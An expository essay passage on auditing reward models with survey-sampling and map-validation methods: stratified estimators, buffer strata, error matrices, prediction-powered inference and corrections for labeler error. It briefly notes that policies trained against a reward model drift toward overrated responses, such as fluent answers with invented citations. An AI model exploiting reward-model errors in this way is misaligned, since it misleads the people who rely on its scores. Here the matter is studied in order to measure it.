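Strata based on a map's own classes work badly when the map misses a few cases of something rare. In a deforestation study, for example, the map may show most of the region as stable forest. If the sample from that huge stratum includes one missed clearing, that clearing will represent a large area in the estimate.

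A reward model that approves nearly everything creates the same problem. Suppose it approves 99,000 of 100,000 responses, and 250 of those approved are bad. A random sample of 400 approved responses will contain about one bad response on average. Each bad response in the sample counts for about 248 approved responses, so the estimate will be 0 if the sample contains none, 248 if it contains one and 495 if it contains two. The standard error is about 248, roughly as large as the true count.

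Geographers reduce this problem with a buffer stratum, a strip around the mapped clearings that they sample more heavily because missed clearings tend to be there. Pixels on the edge of a clearing are often part forest and part bare ground, which makes them easy to misclassify, whereas forest far from any mapped clearing seldom contains a missed one. *Continuous monitoring of land change activities and post-disturbance dynamics from Landsat time series* (Arévalo, Olofsson and Woodcock, 2020) reports that adding a buffer reduced the uncertainty of area estimates by up to 98 percent in a part of the Colombian Amazon where primary forest covered almost 90 percent of the land.

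Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* that wide intervals can prevent a country from proving that deforestation has fallen, and so from receiving payments that depend on proof. They offer ways to split large stable strata but call for more research before making further recommendations.

For a reward model, the obvious buffer is a band of scores just above the cutoff. If 240 of the 250 bad responses were among the 4,000 lowest-scoring approved ones, labeling 200 responses from that band and 200 from the other 95,000 would reduce the standard error from 248 to about 95. If the bad responses were instead spread evenly among all the approved ones, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the same design would raise the standard error to about 340, because half of the labels would go to only 4 percent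 of the approved responses.

Some geographers already define nearness by score instead of distance. A conference abstract, *Improved area estimation technique based on the stratification of forest and forest change area*, reports that spatial buffers have not always worked and proposes a buffer based on each pixel's estimated probability of change.

Whether this works for behavior depends on why the reward model errs. If most errors occur when it can barely separate good responses from bad ones, they will lie near the cutoff. But a fluent answer with an invented citation may score near the top, and training a policy against the reward model favors such answers. Nearness in embeddings has a different weakness, because a correct calculation and the same calculation with one wrong digit may have nearly identical embeddings. A third option is to add a conversation's other responses to the buffer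 whenever the reward model rejects one. This seems sensible if one misunderstanding affects several replies, but there is no guarantee that it does. A small first sample from inside and outside the proposed buffer can give an early indication of whether the buffer contains the missed cases.

### Regions that cut across strata

A developer who didn't stratify before sampling can still use strata in the analysis, which is called post-stratification. Suppose experts label a simple random sample of 400 responses from a log. By chance, 60 of them, or 15 percent, are medical, although medical responses make up only 10 percent of the log. The reward model misjudges 18 of the 60 medical responses and 17 of the other 340. The unweighted error rate is 8.75 percent, but weighting the two groups by their true shares gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 percent. The developer needs to know how many responses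 in the log belong to each group, and should define the groups without looking at where the errors fell.

The opposite problem arises when someone asks about a region that the strata ignore. Suppose the developer labelled 90 of 9,000 approved responses and 100 of 1,000 rejected ones, and a reader now wants the error rate for answers in Portuguese. Each approved response in the sample stands for 100 responses and each rejected one for 10. The sample contains 9 approved answers in Portuguese, one of them misjudged, and 20 rejected ones, 8 of them misjudged. The estimate is

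$$\frac{1\times 100 + 8\times 10}{9\times 100 + 20\times 10} = \frac{180}{1100} \approx 16\%$$

A plain count would have given 9 out of 29, or 31 percent. The weighted figure is nearly unbiased in large samples, but here one approved answer accounts for more than half of the estimated errors. Collecting more labels would fix this, and the existing ones would still be useful. *Adapting a global stratified random sample for regional estimation of forest cover change* (2011) shows that analysts can add sample units in one region by the same stratified procedure, and that the old and new units together form a valid stratified sample of that region. The paper tests this on deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon.

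Extra labels of this kind are often necessary because good overall accuracy can hide local problems, such as the errors along riverbanks. The CEOS protocol advises caution in using a map for a region, country or locality if it has only been validated globally, and encourages users to assess the area they care about. The same applies to reward models. If legal questions make up 2 percent of a log and the reward model misjudges 40 percent of the answers to them, those errors add only 0.8 percentage points to its overall error rate.

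Making every region of possible interest a stratum from the start can require too many labels. Ten task types, five score bins and four languages make 200 strata. A common rule of thumb in mapping is to take at least 50 samples per stratum, which would mean 10,000 labels. One global map used 149 strata, and its validation needed 21,752 sites and 30 regional experts. Stehman and Foody recommend merging small classes, for example by putting every change from cropland to something else into a single stratum for cropland loss. Only the strata that are also reporting regions need enough labels for a useful estimate of their own. A stratum that serves only to improve the overall precision needs just two labels, the minimum for estimating its variance.

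### Measured error and predicted error

Map users often want to know whether a particular pixel is right, which they can't learn from an error rate for a whole region. Tyukavina and colleagues describe two common ways to make a local quality map, which shows the likely quality of each pixel's label. One uses the classifier's uncertainty. Under the protocol, this does not count as validation, because it shows only where the classifier has trouble separating the classes in its training data, not whether its labels are right. The other uses independently checked places to predict how likely the map is to be right between them. Under the protocol, this can supplement measured error rates but not replace them.

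A reward model's uncertainty estimates, like a classifier's, can only be checked with labels. If the model's scores imply an 88 percent chance that a labeler prefers one response to another, we need labels to find out whether labelers prefer the higher-scored response in 88 percent of such pairs in a given log.

A developer can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The system generates a video of what a proposed series of movements would probably look like, and a reward model scores the video. The highest-scoring proposal may then replace an existing example in the robot's training data. However, a grasp that looks firm in the video may slip in practice.

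To learn when this happens, the researchers paired 32,000 imagined videos with recordings of the same movements carried out in a simulator. They then trained a small neural network, the auditor, to recognize proposals that the reward model had greatly overrated. A proposal counted as greatly overrated if, on a scale from 0 to 1, its predicted score was at least 0.58, its score when carried out was at most 0.42, and the gap between the two was at least 0.20. The auditor receives the reward model's predictions, measures of their uncertainty and simple statistics about the video, but no information about what happened when the robot moved.

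In the test, the reward model scored a new proposal above the existing example in 310 cases, and it had greatly overrated 23 of those proposals. When one overrated proposal and one other were picked at random, the auditor assigned the higher risk to the overrated one 77 percent of the time. Among the fifth of proposals with the highest predicted risk, 14 of 62 were overrated, compared with 1 of 62 in the lowest-risk fifth. Using the auditor to reject risky proposals raised the trained robot's average success rate in simulation from 74.78 to 76.25 percent. However, 59 of the 111 replacements it allowed were worse than the examples they replaced.

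Unlike a random sample, such an auditor gives every item a risk score, which a developer can use to filter training data or to decide which responses a person should look at first. The scores could also define strata. With the error rates from this test, proportional sampling from the highest fifth, the lowest fifth and the rest would reduce the variance of the overall estimate by about 9 percent.

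The auditor can't replace the random sample, because its risk scores are predictions. The researchers could calculate the figures of 14 in 62 and 1 in 62 only because they had the real outcome for every proposal. The auditor may also miss kinds of error absent from its training data, which a random sample can include even if nobody foresaw them. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new feedback the auditor would need if the models or the proposals changed, as they would while a policy is still in training.

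## From labelled sample to error estimate

Premise 3 requires the estimator to match the design, so the formula has to reflect how likely each response was to enter the sample. Suppose a developer has a log of one million responses from a frozen policy, and a reward model that accepts or rejects each one. The developer divides the log into three strata: accepted responses with ordinary scores (A), accepted responses with scores in the top 5 percent (B), and rejected responses (C). Experts then label 200 randomly chosen responses from each stratum.

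| Stratum | Share of the log | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Reward model is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepted, ordinary score | 70% | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| B: accepted, top score | 5% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| C: rejected | 25% | 20 | 180 | 90% |

The reward model is correct on 490 of the 600 labelled responses, or 81.7 percent. This is not its accuracy on the log, because a third of the labels come from B, which holds only a twentieth of the log's responses. The simple count therefore gives B nearly seven times its proper weight.

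### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Let the log contain N responses, with N_h of them in stratum h, so that the stratum's weight is W_h = N_h/N. As before, let e be 1 for a response that the reward model misjudges and 0 for any other. If p_h is the error rate in stratum h, the error rate on the whole log is

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i = \sum_h W_h\, p_h$$

So far this is only arithmetic. Nobody knows the p_h, so the developer replaces each one with the share of the n_h labelled responses in that stratum that the reward model misjudged:

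$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h$$

For the audit, this gives an overall error rate of 0.70 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.0 percent, so the reward model's overall accuracy is 92.0 percent.

To see why the estimator is unbiased, let I be 1 for a response that enters the sample and 0 for one that doesn't. The sample share in stratum h is then a sum over the entire stratum, in which the unsampled responses contribute nothing:

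$$\hat p_h = \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i \in h} I_i\, e_i$$

Only the I's are random. Each e is a fixed fact about one response, whether or not anyone ever looks at it. Every response in the stratum has the same chance of selection, n_h/N_h, so that is the average value of its I over all the samples the developer could draw. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_h] = \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i \in h} \frac{n_h}{N_h}\, e_i = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{i \in h} e_i = p_h$$

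Multiplying by the weights and adding up the strata gives p. For example, if a stratum has three responses and one is misjudged, there are three possible samples of two responses. Two of these samples include the misjudged response and give an error rate of one half, and the other gives zero. The three estimates average to the true rate of one third, although no single sample gives that rate.

The proof does depend on the experts' labels being right, because the e's come from those labels.

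Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, derive the same estimator for the accuracy of any classifier. They point out that if a classifier were right about everything in one stratum and wrong about everything in the other, one label from each would give its exact accuracy. Real strata are less uniform, but in several of their tests stratified sampling still reduced the estimate's variance by more than 65 percent compared with simple random sampling.

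A more general version of the formula, named after the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson, works for any probability sample. It divides each sampled error by π, that response's inclusion probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

In stratum A, π is 200/700,000, so each labelled response stands for 3,500 responses in the log. Each one in B stands for 250, and each one in C for 1,250. The 10, 80 and 20 errors in the samples from A, B and C therefore represent 35,000, 20,000 and 25,000 errors in the log. That makes 80,000 errors in a million responses, or 8 percent again.

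The formula needs every π to be above zero (premise 2). To estimate the variance without bias, every pair of items must also have some chance of entering the sample together, according to Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*. A developer who picks a random starting point in the log and takes every 5,000th response from there violates this second condition, because two neighboring responses can never both be chosen. The estimated error rate is still unbiased, and Tyukavina and colleagues report that the standard variance formulas usually overstate the uncertainty of such samples.

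Problems can also arise after the sample is drawn. If the experts give up on a dozen very long conversations, analysts can't simply leave those conversations out of the calculation. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, say that a sampled place that nobody can label has, in effect, an inclusion probability of zero. They ask analysts to report how many such places there were. When there are many, analysts can only judge subjectively how well the remaining sample represents the region.

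### The standard error

The strata are sampled separately, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of the stratum's weight:

$$V(\hat p) = \sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

To estimate the variance from the sample, the developer uses the observed error rates and divides by n_h − 1 instead of n_h, which makes the variance estimate unbiased too. The formula leaves out a factor of 1 − n_h/N_h, which matters only when the experts label a sizable part of a stratum. The largest share they label is 0.4 percent, in stratum B.

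For the audit, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for overall accuracy runs from 89.6 to 94.4 percent. Stratum A contributes 79 percent of the variance and B contributes 2 percent. Moving some of B's labels to A would have made the overall estimate more precise, but the audit gave B so many in order to learn about that stratum. B's estimated accuracy is 60 percent, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

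The formula is misleading when a stratum's sample contains no errors, because it then estimates that stratum's variance as zero, as if the developer knew that the reward model never errs there. Yet if the true error rate were 1 percent, about one in seven samples of 200 would contain no errors. Tyukavina and colleagues say that the choice of method for calculating confidence intervals is still being researched.

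### The error matrix

The overall error rate combines two different mistakes, accepting bad responses and rejecting good ones. The error matrix separates them. If n_ij is the number of labelled responses from stratum i that the experts put in class j, the estimated share of the log in that cell is

$$\hat p_{ij} = W_i\, \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

where n_i is the number of labels in the stratum. For bad responses in A, this is 0.70 × 10/200 = 3.5 percent. Olofsson and colleagues ask analysts to report these shares and not the raw counts, because the counts depend on how the labels were divided among the strata.

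| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepted, ordinary score | 66.5% | 3.5% | 70% |
| B: accepted, top score | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5% |
| C: rejected | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

User's accuracy for "accept" is the share of accepted responses that are good, 69.5/75 = 92.7 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The other 7.3 percent is accepted error, about 55,000 responses. Producer's accuracy for "bad" is 22.5/28 = 80.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The reward model therefore accepts about a fifth of the bad responses in the log, even though its overall accuracy is 92 percent.

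The result for B is even further from the overall figure:

| | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 92.0% | 1.2 points |
| B: accepted, top score | 60.0% | 3.5 points |

B makes up 5 percent of the log but contains a quarter of the reward model's errors and 36 percent of its accepted errors. If a developer used this reward model to pick the highest-scoring responses as training examples, two in five would be bad. The overall figure is still correct for this log, but its weights come from one frozen policy, and further training could move more responses into B.

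Overall accuracy, the cells of the matrix and the share of responses that are truly good are weighted sums, so the proof above shows that their estimates are exactly unbiased. Producer's accuracy is always a ratio of two estimates, because the number of bad responses in the log is unknown. Its estimate is only approximately unbiased, since the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. For example, if the numerator is 10 and the denominator is equally likely to be 20 or 40, the ratio averages 0.375, but dividing 10 by the average denominator of 30 gives about 0.333.

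User's accuracy is exactly unbiased in this audit. A and B together contain all the accepted responses, so the developer divides by a known number, 750,000. If the strata were task types, each would contain both accepted and rejected responses. The usual estimator would then divide by an estimated number of accepted ones:

$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} x_i/\pi_i}$$

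Here x is 1 for an accepted response, and y is 1 for an accepted response that is truly good. The same formula gives producer's accuracy for "bad" if x marks the bad responses and y marks the bad ones that the model rejected. It also gives the error rate for any region that cuts across the strata.

The bias of such ratios is usually small. For producer's accuracy in the audit, it is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 3.2. Olofsson and colleagues accept estimators that are unbiased or consistent. A consistent estimator gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the sample grows. But a ratio can be far from the true value when its denominator is estimated from only a few labels.

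### Why kappa is discouraged

Many older map validations also report the kappa coefficient, which is meant to remove the agreement that would occur by chance. If p_o is the overall accuracy and p_e is the expected chance agreement, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the audit, the reward model accepts 75 percent of responses and 72 percent of all responses are good, so chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.61. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.61)/0.39 = 0.79.

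Olofsson and colleagues strongly discourage using kappa, for reasons that apply equally to reward models. The reward model has a 92 percent chance of being right about a random response, whereas its kappa of 0.79 is not the probability of anything a user would encounter. Kappa also corrects for the agreement expected if the model assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions, which no reward model does. And since kappa rises and falls closely with overall accuracy, it adds little information.

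Tyukavina and colleagues explain that researchers introduced kappa partly because overall accuracy can look excellent for a map that misses a rare class completely. Kappa does expose a reward model that accepts everything, because such a model scores 0. But its producer's accuracy for "bad" would also be 0, which shows more specifically that the model fails to identify any bad items.

### Why geographers do not count pixels

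According to the error matrix, 72 percent of the responses in the log are good, but the reward model accepts 75 percent. The percentages differ because the model wrongly accepts more responses than it wrongly rejects. Of the 750,000 responses it accepts, 55,000 are bad, and it rejects 25,000 good ones, so the log contains 720,000 good responses in total. The estimate of 72 percent has a standard error of 1.2 points, which puts the upper limit of its confidence interval at 74.4 percent, just below the share the model accepts.

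Geographers face the same problem when a government wants to know how much forest it has lost. They estimate the area from the reference labels of a random sample, often the same sample that they use to measure the map's accuracy. They could instead count the pixels that the map shows as deforested and multiply by the area of a pixel. That result would have no sampling error, because the count covers the whole map, but it would include all the map's mistakes, and using a larger map wouldn't remove them.

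Olofsson and colleagues work through an invented example, a map of forest change between 2000 and 2010. The map covers 900,000 hectares in ten million pixels and shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation, 2 percent of the area. Analysts label 640 random pixels: 75 from mapped deforestation, 75 from mapped forest gain, 165 from mapped stable forest and 325 from mapped stable non-forest. Of the 75 pixels mapped as deforestation, 66 were deforested. The analysts also find deforestation at one pixel mapped as stable forest and two mapped as stable non-forest.

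Correcting for the nine false alarms subtracts 2,160 hectares from the mapped area. Correcting for the three missed clearings adds about 5,320 hectares, because each represents a large area of land. The resulting estimate is 21,158 hectares, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 6,158 hectares. Overall accuracy is 95 percent. For deforestation, user's accuracy is 88 percent and producer's accuracy is 75 percent, plus or minus 21 percentage points.

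The interval runs from 15,000 to about 27,300 hectares, a width that is unsurprising when three pixels supply a quarter of the estimated deforestation. It includes the map's own figure, so this sample can't show that the map is wrong about the total. Of the 640 labels, 69 are deforestation, so using the sample without weights would give an estimate of about 97,000 hectares, which is far worse than counting the map's pixels.

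A map with high overall accuracy can still give a wrong total. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, show this with a crop map of Iowa. They took 100,000 points from the map, treated its labels as the truth, and added errors to a copy. Maize covered 35 percent of the points. When they relabelled a random 40 percent of the points as something other than maize, the copy was still 86 percent accurate, but counting its maize points gave a share of only 21 percent. When they instead relabelled points at random with maize in its true proportion, the count stayed near 35 percent however many points they changed. If every point were relabelled this way, accuracy would be only about 55 percent, but the total would still be right. A total is biased when the number of maize points labelled as something else differs from the number of other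 points labelled as maize, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

This also happens outside simulations. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which people labelled high-resolution images of the world's drylands and arrived at 40 to 47 percent more forest than earlier map-based estimates.

Geographers used to call estimates from labelled samples "error-adjusted", but Tyukavina and colleagues now advise against the term because it suggests that the analyst starts with the map's total and corrects it. The estimate actually comes from the reference labels, and the map only supplies the strata, which reduce the standard error. An analyst could estimate the forest area from a simple random sample without a map.

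Mean predicted reward is the equivalent of a pixel count. It averages the reward model's scores, including its mistakes. If a policy's new responses are ones that the reward model overrates, the average can rise while their true quality stays the same or falls. Scoring another million responses would make the average more precise but would not remove this bias.

Raising the cutoff until the reward model accepts exactly 72 percent of the log would only balance the two kinds of error. The model would still accept bad responses and reject good ones, in equal numbers. Tyukavina and colleagues make this point about map makers, who sometimes choose the version of a map whose pixel count agrees with the estimate from the sample.

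### Scores on a scale

A reward model that predicts a number doesn't need a cutoff for this kind of audit. The developer can estimate its mean error directly. For each sampled response, let d be the predicted score minus the reference score. The estimate and its variance have the same form as before, with the average of d in each stratum in place of the error rate and the sample variance s² of d in place of p(1 − p):

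$$\hat d = \sum_h W_h\, \bar d_h, \qquad \hat V(\hat d) = \sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{s_h^2}{n_h}$$

Suppose the reward model predicts what percentage of hidden unit tests a program will pass, and the log's strata have the same weights as in the audit. The experts run the tests on the sampled programs. On average, the predictions are 2 points too high in stratum A, 27 points too high in B and 4 points too low in C. The mean error is 0.70 × 2 + 0.05 × 27 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 points.

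That number is small despite a very large error in B, because positive and negative errors cancel. To avoid this cancellation, the developer can also estimate the mean absolute error, using the same formula with the absolute value of each d. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the developer has to use score gaps instead of raw scores, as explained earlier.

### Several reward models and very large logs

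As with maps, one labelled sample can serve for several reward models if the strata and weights stay the same. Suppose the developer tests a second model on the same 600 responses, and it misjudges 14 of those from A, 40 from B and 20 from C. It makes fewer errors in the sample, 74 against the first model's 110, but its weighted error rate is 0.70 × 7 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.4 percent, slightly higher than the first model's 8.0. The raw count is biased against the first model because B consists of the responses to which that model gave its highest scores, where it was most likely to overrate.

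The second model's user's accuracy is a ratio estimate, because its accepted responses may come from all three strata.

The developer should compare the two error rates by taking the difference between the models' errors on each response and estimating the mean difference. Errors that both models make then cancel. If the models share 6 errors in A, 30 in B and 16 in C, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 if the two results are treated as coming from separate samples. Either way, a difference of 0.4 points is too small to say which model is better on this log. "Good" also has to mean the same thing for both reward models, just as Tyukavina and colleagues ask for harmonized class definitions when analysts compare maps.

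All of this assumes that the reward model has scored the entire log, so the developer knows the stratum weights exactly. Scoring every response may take too much compute if the model writes a long critique before each score. The developer could instead have it score a random 10,000 of the million responses, divide those into strata, and choose responses to label from them. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. The weights are then estimates, which adds some variance.

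*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) works out the variance for a similar problem, in which a language model grades every essay in an experiment and people grade only some. One part of the variance comes from having people grade only some of the essays, and the other would remain even if they had graded them all. For the audit, the second part is approximately p(1 − p) divided by the number of responses in the first phase. With 10,000 responses, it gives a standard error of 0.27 points. Because the variances add, rather than the standard errors, the overall standard error still rounds to 1.2 points. With a first phase of only 1,000 responses, the second part alone would give a standard error of 0.86 points, and B would have only about 50 responses left to label.

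### Prediction-powered inference

Counting the reward model's verdicts gives a precise but biased estimate, and there are few unbiased expert labels to correct it with. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small labelled sample with a large set of machine predictions to produce valid confidence intervals, without assuming anything about how the predictions were made. The intervals are narrower when the predictions are better.

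For a mean, the formula is simple. Let ŷ be the prediction and y the reference label, and let the experts label a simple random sample of n responses from a log of N. The estimate is the mean prediction over the whole log, minus the mean error of the predictions in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (\hat y_i - y_i)$$

The first term is the pixel count, and the second corrects it. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator, as Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) note in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. Dagdoug and Haziza give a short proof that it is unbiased however bad the predictions are. The first term doesn't depend on the sample, and the second averages out to the true mean error by the same argument as for the error rate,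 so the estimate averages out to the true mean. The variance depends on how much the errors ŷ − y vary, so even very biased predictions can be useful if they are all off by about the same amount.

Suppose that instead of sampling by stratum, the developer draws 600 responses at random from the audit's entire log to estimate the share of good ones. The reward model accepted 460 of them, of which 426 are good, and rejected 140, of which 14 are good. The labels alone give an estimate of 440/600, or 73.3 percent. But accepted responses make up 76.7 percent of the sample and only 75 percent of the log, so the sample is slightly too favorable. The mean error of the model's verdicts in the sample is (460 − 440)/600, or 3.3 points. Subtracting this from the log's 75 percent acceptance rate gives a prediction-powered estimate of 71.7 percent.

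*PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter λ that sets how far to rely on the predictions. For a mean, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{log}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the plain average of the labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best value is roughly the covariance of the labels and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions, which is about 0.83 here.

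Geographers use the post-stratified estimator to estimate area. Applied to the same sample, with the accepted and rejected responses as its two groups, it gives 0.75 × 426/460 + 0.25 × 14/140 = 72.0 percent.

| Estimate of the share of good responses | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 73.3% | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 71.7% | 1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.83 | 72.0% | 1.1 points |
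| Post-stratified | 72.0% | 1.1 points |

Lu and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no quantity, the tuned prediction-powered estimate and the post-stratified one have nearly the same center and width when the number of predictions is large, which explains why the last two rows agree. They also connect prediction-powered inference to the regression estimator in Cochran's textbook, which has the same form as the formula with λ. Geographers who estimate areas have therefore used a closely related method for decades. The newer method also handles quantities such as regression coefficients, for which the post-stratified area estimator has no equivalent.

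Lu and colleagues compared the methods by estimating deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,386 labelled points and a map of 4.4 billion pixels. Prediction-powered inference made the estimate as precise as one from 1.8 times as many labels without the map. The figure was 1.9 for post-stratification and about 2.4 for the stratified estimator, with or without prediction-powered inference. The stratified estimator did best because other researchers had designed its strata around forest disturbance before drawing the sample.

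Fogliato and colleagues found something similar when estimating the accuracy of image classifiers. Stratifying by the classifier's confidence gave the same precision with about a tenth of the labels on one set of photographs, but made no difference on another. Once they had used the predictions to form strata, the difference estimator performed about as well as the ordinary weighted one. A developer who has already stratified by reward score therefore shouldn't expect the difference estimator to add its full gain. Mozer and colleagues show that combining stratification with the difference estimator can still help when the average error of the predictions differs from stratum to stratum.

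The example above estimates the quality of the responses, not the reward model's error rate. To estimate the error rate in the same way, the developer needs a predicted error for each pair. If a reward model's scores imply an 88 percent chance that it has ordered a pair correctly, the predicted error for that pair is 0.12. The formula then corrects these predictions using the errors that the experts find, so the implied chances don't have to be right.

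Poor predictions can increase the standard error in the original version of prediction-powered inference, which fixes λ at 1, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says they merely fail to improve efficiency. If the verdicts in the example were coin tosses, subtracting them would add noise and raise the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.7. *PPI++* largely removes this danger by choosing λ from the data, which would put λ close to 0 here. This introduces a slight bias, because λ then depends on the sample. Tyukavina and colleagues describe the same trade-off for maps, where the difference estimator is unbiased at any sample size, while the regression estimator has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

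The guarantee also fails if the predictions depend on the labels used to correct them. If a developer retrained the reward model on the 600 new labels and then measured its errors on the same 600 responses, the measured errors would be too small, and so would the correction. Dagdoug and Haziza recommend cross-fitting, in which the developer splits the labels into parts, trains on some and measures the errors on the rest, then rotates the parts so that every label contributes to the correction.

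## Who supplies the true label

The formulas so far have treated the experts' labels as correct. Premise 4 requires only that the labels be right, or at least better than the reward model's verdicts and independent of its errors. Even this is hard to achieve. Tyukavina and colleagues list studies of how often the people who label satellite images agree. In one, experts disagreed on about 30 percent of cases. In another, they agreed on 88 percent overall, but agreement ranged from 94 percent for water to 46 percent for disturbed land. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because experts can agree on the wrong label, as Foody (2024) points out in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*.

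### Why more labels do not remove the bias

A larger sample shrinks the standard error, but the estimate still converges to the rate of disagreement with the labelers rather than the rate of error. Tyukavina and colleagues report that 100 sites labeled with 99 percent accuracy can give a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 sites labeled with 95 percent accuracy.

In the earlier example, the reward model is right on 90 percent of responses and the labelers are right on 95 percent, independently of the model. The model's measured accuracy therefore averages 86 percent. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is only 0.3 points, but the typical error is 4.0 points, almost all of it bias. If the labels are 99 percent accurate, measured accuracy averages 89.2 percent, and a sample of 100 labels has a typical error of 3.2 points, almost all of it chance. The small sample is not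 always more accurate. For a reward model that is right on 85 percent of responses, the typical errors are 3.5 points for the large sample and 3.7 for the small one. Still, the errors are strikingly close given that one sample is a hundred times the size of the other.

Errors in the reference labels bias area estimates most for rare classes. In an extreme case that Tyukavina and colleagues quote, a class covers 0.5 percent of the land and the reference labels are 80 percent accurate. The estimated area is 20.3 percent, because interpreters wrongly put a fifth of the other land into the class.

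Bad behavior is often rare too. If 1 percent of the responses in a log are bad and labelers label both good and bad responses correctly 95 percent of the time, they will call 5.9 percent of the log bad, of which 0.95 points are bad responses and 4.95 points are good ones. More than four in five of the responses they call bad are therefore good.

Labeler errors also distort the measured accuracy of the reward model. Suppose 20 percent of responses are bad, the reward model is right on 90 percent of each kind, and the labelers are right on 95 percent of each kind. The model's producer's accuracy for "bad" is 90 percent, but the audit will show about 76 percent, because many of the responses that the labelers call bad are good ones that the model was right to accept.

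### Correcting for the labelers' mistakes

If the developer knows how often the labelers err, there is a correction. Let α be the share of bad responses that the labelers call bad, β the share of good responses that they call good, and p the true share of bad responses. On average, the labelers will report

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \alpha p + (1-\beta)(1-p)$$

Solving for p gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

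$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}$$

If the reported error rate is 5.9 percent and labelers are right 95 percent of the time, the true error rate is (0.059 − 0.05)/0.90, or 1 percent.

If the labelers are right 96 percent of the time on good behavior but the developer still believes the figure is 95, they will report 4.91 percent, and the formula will turn this into −0.1 percent. If they are right only 94 percent of the time, the corrected figure will be 2.1 percent. An error of one point in β therefore changes the result by about as much as the quantity being measured. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative result means the assumed accuracies are incompatible with the reported share. When a wrong β gives a positive result, there is no such sign of the error.

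Their example shows how much uncertainty the correction can add. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from β, because the study that validated the test included only 32 women without HIV.

A developer would face the same problem. To keep the standard error to half a percentage point in the 1 percent example, estimating β alone would take about 2,300 responses known to be good. But trustworthy labels on a random sample of 2,300 responses from the log would give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points without any correction. For rare behavior, the correction is therefore worth using only if the trustworthy labels already exist from earlier work.

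Labelers may also be much less than 95 percent accurate, and their accuracy may differ between good and bad responses. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an automatic judge's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. If labelers performed like this on a policy's responses, a 1 percent rate of bad behavior would appear to be 10.3 percent, and a one-point error in β would change the corrected rate by almost 3 points.

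A developer who can get trustworthy labels on a random part of the sample can instead treat the ordinary labels as predictions and use the difference estimator. This method needs no assumption about α and β, but it may reduce the variance only slightly. In the 1 percent example, adding even unlimited ordinary labels would make the variance only 14 percent lower than with the trustworthy labels alone.

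To correct a reward model's accepted error, the developer applies Rogan and Gladen's formula to the accepted responses alone, so α and β must be the labelers' accuracies on those responses. If the labelers err independently of the reward model, their accuracies are the same on accepted responses as on any others. But if they tend to miss the same bad responses as the reward model, they will miss a larger share of the bad responses it accepted, and α measured on other responses will be too high.

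### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose the reward model is wrong on a share *a* of the responses, the labelers are wrong on a share *b*, and both are wrong on a share *c*. When there are only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same response match, so the model and the labelers disagree on

$$a + b - 2c$$

In the same example, where the model is wrong on 10 percent of responses and the labelers on 5 percent, the measured error rate is 14 percent if their errors are independent. If the model also misjudges every response that the labelers get wrong, the measured rate is 5 percent. The measured rate equals the true rate of 10 percent when half of the labelers' mistakes are shared, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the two sets of errors. The correlation therefore doesn't have to be high for the reward model to look better than it is.

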